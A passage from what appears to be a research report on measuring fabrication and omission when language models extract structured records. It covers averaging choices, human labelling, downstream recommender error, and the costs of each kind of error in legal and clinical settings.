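| Model A | 1 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 50% | 10% |
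| Model B | 0 of 1 | 3 of 9 | 17% | 30% |

Model B fabricates less than model A if every review counts equally, but more if every triple does. ADR, OFR and the metrics of Singh and colleagues average over records. The rate of nonexistent SNOMED CT codes is instead a share of all the codes a model wrote, so documents with many codes affect it more.

*An Analysis of the Semantic Annotation Task on the Linked Data Cloud* (2018) recommends averaging by document when the document is the relevant context, and pooling when each item can be considered on its own. A hospital that wants to know how far it can trust a typical note should average over notes. A company that adds up opinions about prices should pool them, because every false triple distorts the total equally.

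Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use that are both called macro F1. One computes F1 for each class and averages the results, while the other averages precision and recall across classes and computes F1 from those averages. In one of their examples, a program sorts 10,200 items into two classes and gets 200 right. It labels all 100 items of the first class correctly, but also puts 10,000 of the 10,100 items of the second class in the first. Precision is about 0.01 for the first class and 1 for the second, and recall is the reverse. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.02, but the F1 of the averages is 0.505. Opitz and Burst show that the formulas can also rank two systems differently, so they recommend the first formula and ask researchers to say which one they used.

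### One set of labels for every metric

None of these studies scored the same set of extracted records with all four kinds of metric and compared the results with human labels for each type of error. A test that did so would settle most of the question, but it would need a collection of sources, the records that several dozen systems extracted from them, a permitted vocabulary and an answer key with null fields. People would mark each triple as copied, reworded, inferred, invented or wrongly combined, note separately whether its aspect or relation was in the permitted vocabulary, and list what each record left out.

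The closest existing work studies the reverse task, generating text from structured data. *XQDT* (2026) compares metrics with human labels for missing and added content in the generated texts. Prompted LLM judges tended to report too many errors and did substantially worse than models trained for the task. The trained models were much better at identifying omitted and incorrect triples than at identifying exactly which triple a text had added. If the same is true of extraction, metrics may be least precise about invented content, which fabrication rates are meant to count.

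Annotators would have to check about 1,050 triples from each system to reliably distinguish one that fabricates 5% of its triples from one that fabricates 8%. Few tools are suited to this labelling. *TripleGrader* (2026) offers a platform for grading triples because its developers had to export scores from two existing tools and calculate the agreement between annotators separately.

At least two people should label each triple, since human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, two language models agreed with each other and disagreed with the original human label on about 9% of examples. New reviewers who settled the conflicts between labels and models chose "hallucination" in 83% of cases in one dataset and 73% in the other.

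With such labels, researchers could rank the systems separately by inventions, wrong combinations, omissions and departures from the list, and then check which of these rankings each metric matches. If ADR matched the ranking by departures from the list but not the one by inventions, it would be a good measure of how well a model keeps to the list, but not of which model fabricates least.

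## Whether less fabrication makes the records more useful

Even a perfect ranking by fabrication wouldn't show which system's records are most useful. Nie and Sun tested usefulness by giving the triples from their ten models to recommender systems, which predict a user's star rating for a product. They report a non-monotonic relationship between fabrication and prediction error, meaning that error doesn't consistently rise or fall as fabrication increases. Models that drifted somewhat from the list often led to better predictions than models that hardly drifted. If they are right, choosing the extraction model with the lowest ADR could make the recommendations worse.

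### Why some drift might help

Nie and Sun suggest that what their metrics count as mild hallucination is often useful rewording. If one reviewer calls a laptop "incredibly fast" and another writes that it "starts in seconds", a recommender that receives both phrases verbatim may not connect them. If the extraction model records both as "fast", the recommender can learn that both reviewers care about speed. An aspect outside the list, such as "battery life", can also give the recommender information it would otherwise miss.

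They also suggest that models with very low rates are too cautious and leave out opinions that don't fit the list or the wording neatly. Results from another benchmark, *EPPCMinerBen* (2026), make this plausible. It tests extraction from messages between patients and their healthcare providers. The reasoning model QwQ had a precision of about 79% but found only about 55% of the relevant evidence, while Llama 3.3-70B, without worked examples, found 89.8% of the evidence with a precision of 58.7%.

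A recommender may even tolerate real fabrications, because it learns from many reviews. If a model invents praise for some reviews and complaints for others, the errors partly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out if the model always invented praise about the price.

### Testing the claim on the published results

The experiment used about 2.9 million reviews of musical instruments, industrial products and Yelp restaurants. Nie and Sun fed each model's triples into three existing recommenders, EFM, ANR and TGNN. They measured the mean squared error, the average of (predicted rating − actual rating)², so a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error.

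The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between ADR and this error. A negative value means that models with more drift tended to have less error. The values in brackets leave out the two DeepSeek models. Nie and Sun don't publish these correlations. They were calculated for this report from Nie and Sun's scores, as were the other correlations and group averages below.

| Recommender | Musical instruments | Industrial products | Yelp restaurants |
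|---|---|---|---|
| EFM | −0.62 (−0.50) | 0.05 (0.24) | −0.16 (0.43) |
| ANR | −0.28 (0.10) | −0.38 (−0.24) | −0.33 (0.06) |
| TGNN | −0.55 (−0.55) | −0.04 (0.31) | −0.16 (0.38) |

With all ten models included, eight of the nine correlations are negative, so more drift tended to go with less error. But none reaches 0.65 in magnitude, so any of them could be due to chance. The nine correlations also aren't independent tests, because each uses the same ten models.

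The two DeepSeek models account for much of the pattern. Without them, six of the nine correlations are positive. The 14B DeepSeek model had the lowest or second-lowest ADR on every set of reviews and the highest error in seven of the nine comparisons. Its low drift may not be the reason for its high error. Nie and Sun suggest that training for long reasoning adds noise to the DeepSeek models' extractions, which is a different problem from too much caution.

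A correlation near zero could also hide a U-shaped relationship, in which error is lowest at moderate drift. Grouping the models by ADR and averaging TGNN's error within each group gives a rough check:

| Models | Musical instruments | Industrial products | Yelp restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with least drift | 1.152 | 1.287 | 1.347 |
| Middle four | 1.139 | 1.278 | 1.339 |
| Three with most drift | 1.123 | 1.283 | 1.340 |

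The models with the least drift had the highest average error on all three sets, as the claim predicts, although this group always includes the 14B DeepSeek model. The results show little sign that too much drift does harm. On musical instruments, the models that drifted most had the lowest error, and on Yelp the middle and high groups had almost equal error. Industrial products show a clearer U shape, but it depends on Qwen2.5 14B. Without it, the middle group's average error would be 1.284, slightly worse than the high group's. Perhaps none of the ten models drifted enough to do harm, since the highest ADR was 0.16.

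Models with a lower OFR did not clearly lead to better predictions, as they should have if useful rewording explained the results. For TGNN on musical instruments, rankings by fidelity and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). On industrial products and Yelp, the more faithful models did slightly better (0.24 and 0.43), though these correlations could be due to chance.

Many of the differences in error are tiny. On Yelp, TGNN's errors range from 1.3370 to 1.3538. Taking square roots gives 1.156 and 1.164 stars, so the best and worst extraction models differ by less than a hundredth of a star. Nie and Sun averaged five runs with different random seeds but don't report how much the runs varied. Another five runs might rank the models differently.

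The gaps are wider on musical instruments, where Llama 3.1-8B had the most drift and the lowest error with TGNN. But Llama 3.1-8B was also Nie and Sun's default extraction model, so it had an advantage over the others if they tuned their prompts or recommenders on its output. Leaving it out weakens the correlation for TGNN from −0.55 to −0.38.

The triples may not always have helped. The original TGNN, which finds topics in the reviews without a language model, had an error of 1.1289 on musical instruments. Only three of the ten extraction models improved on that. One was Llama 3.2-3B, which had the lowest OFR on that set and also invented the praise in the laptop record.

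Rating error may not be the best measure of usefulness either. In *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)*, Belguith, Yunus and Abdessalem (2026) adopt HADSF's extraction method but train their recommender to rank products instead of predicting ratings. They argue that ranking relevant products above irrelevant ones matters more than whether a product's predicted rating is 4.5 or 2.5. Fabrication could affect the ranking but have little effect on the average rating error, or vice versa.

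### Fewer inventions, more omissions

The explanation that cautious models leave out too much is hard to check for HADSF, because Nie and Sun don't report how many triples each model extracted. There is certainly a trade-off between avoiding fabrications and leaving things out, though. In the extreme case, an empty record contains no fabrications but leaves out everything.

*From Judgments to Issues*, the study of Italian tax judgments, shows a milder version of this. Only 4 of the 78 issues the model extracted were absent from the source, but it also missed issues that experts had found. Two experts each listed the issues in 35 judgments, and the model found 51 of one expert's 73 issues and 51 of the other's 62. The prompt had asked for the main issues, "typically one or two", which the researchers describe as a deliberate sacrifice of recall for precision. Some of the gap also arises because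 the experts disagreed about where one issue ends and the next begins. On the 20 judgments that both read, one listed 47 issues and the other 37.

Omissions can distort a result even when almost nothing is fabricated. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) used a small model to check whether papers on computer simulations of materials report the settings needed to repeat the simulations. Of the 475 values in the final dataset, 473 had matching evidence in the papers, but the model found only about 70% of the settings they reported. Each setting it missed then looked unreported. Suppose a group of papers reports 100 settings and leaves out 50. A model that finds 70 and invents none will count 80 as unreported, so the unreported share will appear to be 53% instead of 33%.

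A filter that checks individual items against the source can lose far less genuine information than a prompt that tells the model to extract less. In the tax study, software compared each legal reference in the model's output with the references in the judgment and deleted any it couldn't find there. For general legal principles, it also required a match with a list that the experts had approved. This removed 29 of 31 fabricated references and only 7 of 233 genuine ones, which lowered the fabrication rate from 11.7% to 0.9%.

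### When the next step doesn't benefit

More accurate extraction may not help the program that uses the records. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) extracted descriptions of digital twins, which are computer models that exchange data with a physical system such as a crane or an incubator. Six models read five papers and described 21 characteristics of each system, writing "Not in Document" where the paper gave no information. A model then converted the descriptions into a formal specification, and software checked whether the specification was valid.

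In one version, an LLM judge scored each description from 1 to 5 and sent back any that scored below 4. The judge raised accuracy by an average of 2.1% and nearly tripled the processing time. Accuracy here means how often the model and a panel of three people agreed on whether a characteristic was in the paper, so it covers both inventions and omissions but doesn't measure the quality of the descriptions. The judge didn't improve the conversion, which produced a valid specification within four retries in 44.9% of runs without the judge and 44.7% with it, averaged over all models and papers (this report's own calculation). The success rate rose in 12 of the 30 combinations of model and paper, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 7.

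Another version gave the extraction model only selected passages for each group of characteristics. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.5%, but the share of valid specifications rose to 56.4%. Fiter and colleagues explain that the medium and large models mostly answered "Not in Document", which left less to convert and fewer chances for error. Judging the extraction by the share of valid specifications would therefore have favored the least complete records.

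### What each error costs

Ferguson and colleagues point out that a hallucination may introduce false information into whatever uses the records, while an omission loses true information. Which is worse depends on the use. Suppose a model finds a possible value that has a probability p of being correct. Let F be the cost of recording a false value and M the cost of missing a true one. Recording the value has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of pM, so the model should record it when

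p > F / (F + M)

For a shop's recommendations, a false opinion and a missing one may do similar harm, since each leads to a slightly worse suggestion. The threshold for recording an opinion is then about 0.5. In a legal database, an invented citation could mislead a court, while a missing one might only take a lawyer some time to find. If the invention is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.9. For a patient's allergies, an omission can be the more harmful error. A false record of a penicillin allergy usually leads to a different antibiotic, but a missed allergy can kill. If missing it is nine times as harmful, the model should record any allergy with a probability above 0.1, preferably flagged for a clinician to check.

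In medicine, too, omission often seems to be more common than fabrication. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested language models on medication reconciliation, which means working out a patient's current medicines from the records. Average precision was higher than average recall for every combination of model and data format. The paper also cites a manual check of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) argues that failing to find relevant facts will limit clinical tools more than inventing facts will. But a rare invention can do more harm than several omissions, so frequency alone doesn't settle which error deserves more attention.

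The harm from errors also depends on how the next program uses the record. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a research assistant that extracts triples from web pages and uses them to decide what to search for next. Of 6,014 triples, 2.4% were faulty, but only seven of those (0.12% of the total) influenced a search before the system corrected them. Losing triples can even help. In *MemGraphRAG* (2026), removing 40% of low-frequency triples slightly raised a question-answering system's accuracy, from 64.85% to 65.28%, presumably because many of them were off topic.

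Extraction errors do more harm when the records are used in long chains of reasoning. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026) extracts family relationships from stories and then infers how two distant relatives are related. Recording a sister as a cousin can make every later inference wrong, and a missing link can make the question impossible to answer.

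### An experiment that could settle the claim

Comparing ten models can't show how fabrication affects the records' usefulness, because the models also differ in how much they extract and how they word it. A better test would vary the amount of fabrication while keeping the model and the coverage of the reviews the same.

In the closest existing experiment, *KG4RecEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) falsified facts in the knowledge graphs that recommenders use for films, books and music. It replaced between 0 and 100% of the facts with random ones, so that the director of *Dunkirk* might become "Historical Film", and measured how high each recommender ranked the first item that a user liked. Only one of ten recommenders got steadily worse as the share of false facts grew. The others kept between 87% and 102% of their original accuracy. One of them, KTUP, lost only 0.3% on average when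 every fact was false.

False facts may still be harmful. These recommenders also learn from which items each user chose, and most of them evidently relied on that much more than on the facts. If a recommender barely uses its facts, its results can't show whether they are true. The differences in HADSF's results on Yelp may be small for the same reason.

Replacing a true fact with a false one both adds a fabrication and removes a truth, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which they only deleted facts. The truth of the facts mattered slightly more than their number for ordinary users, but slightly less for new users with little history.

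A similar test of HADSF could start with triples that people had checked against the reviews. Four versions of the data would keep all the true triples and add enough invented ones to make up 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the total. Duplicates of true triples could keep these versions the same size. Other versions would add reworded opinions or true opinions about aspects outside the list, and one would contain no triples, to show whether the recommender uses them. Each version would need enough runs to measure random variation. If error were lowest with a moderate share of invented triples, fabrication itself would be useful. If only the rewordings and off-list aspects reduced error, the benefit would come from faithful content that ADR and OFR penalize.
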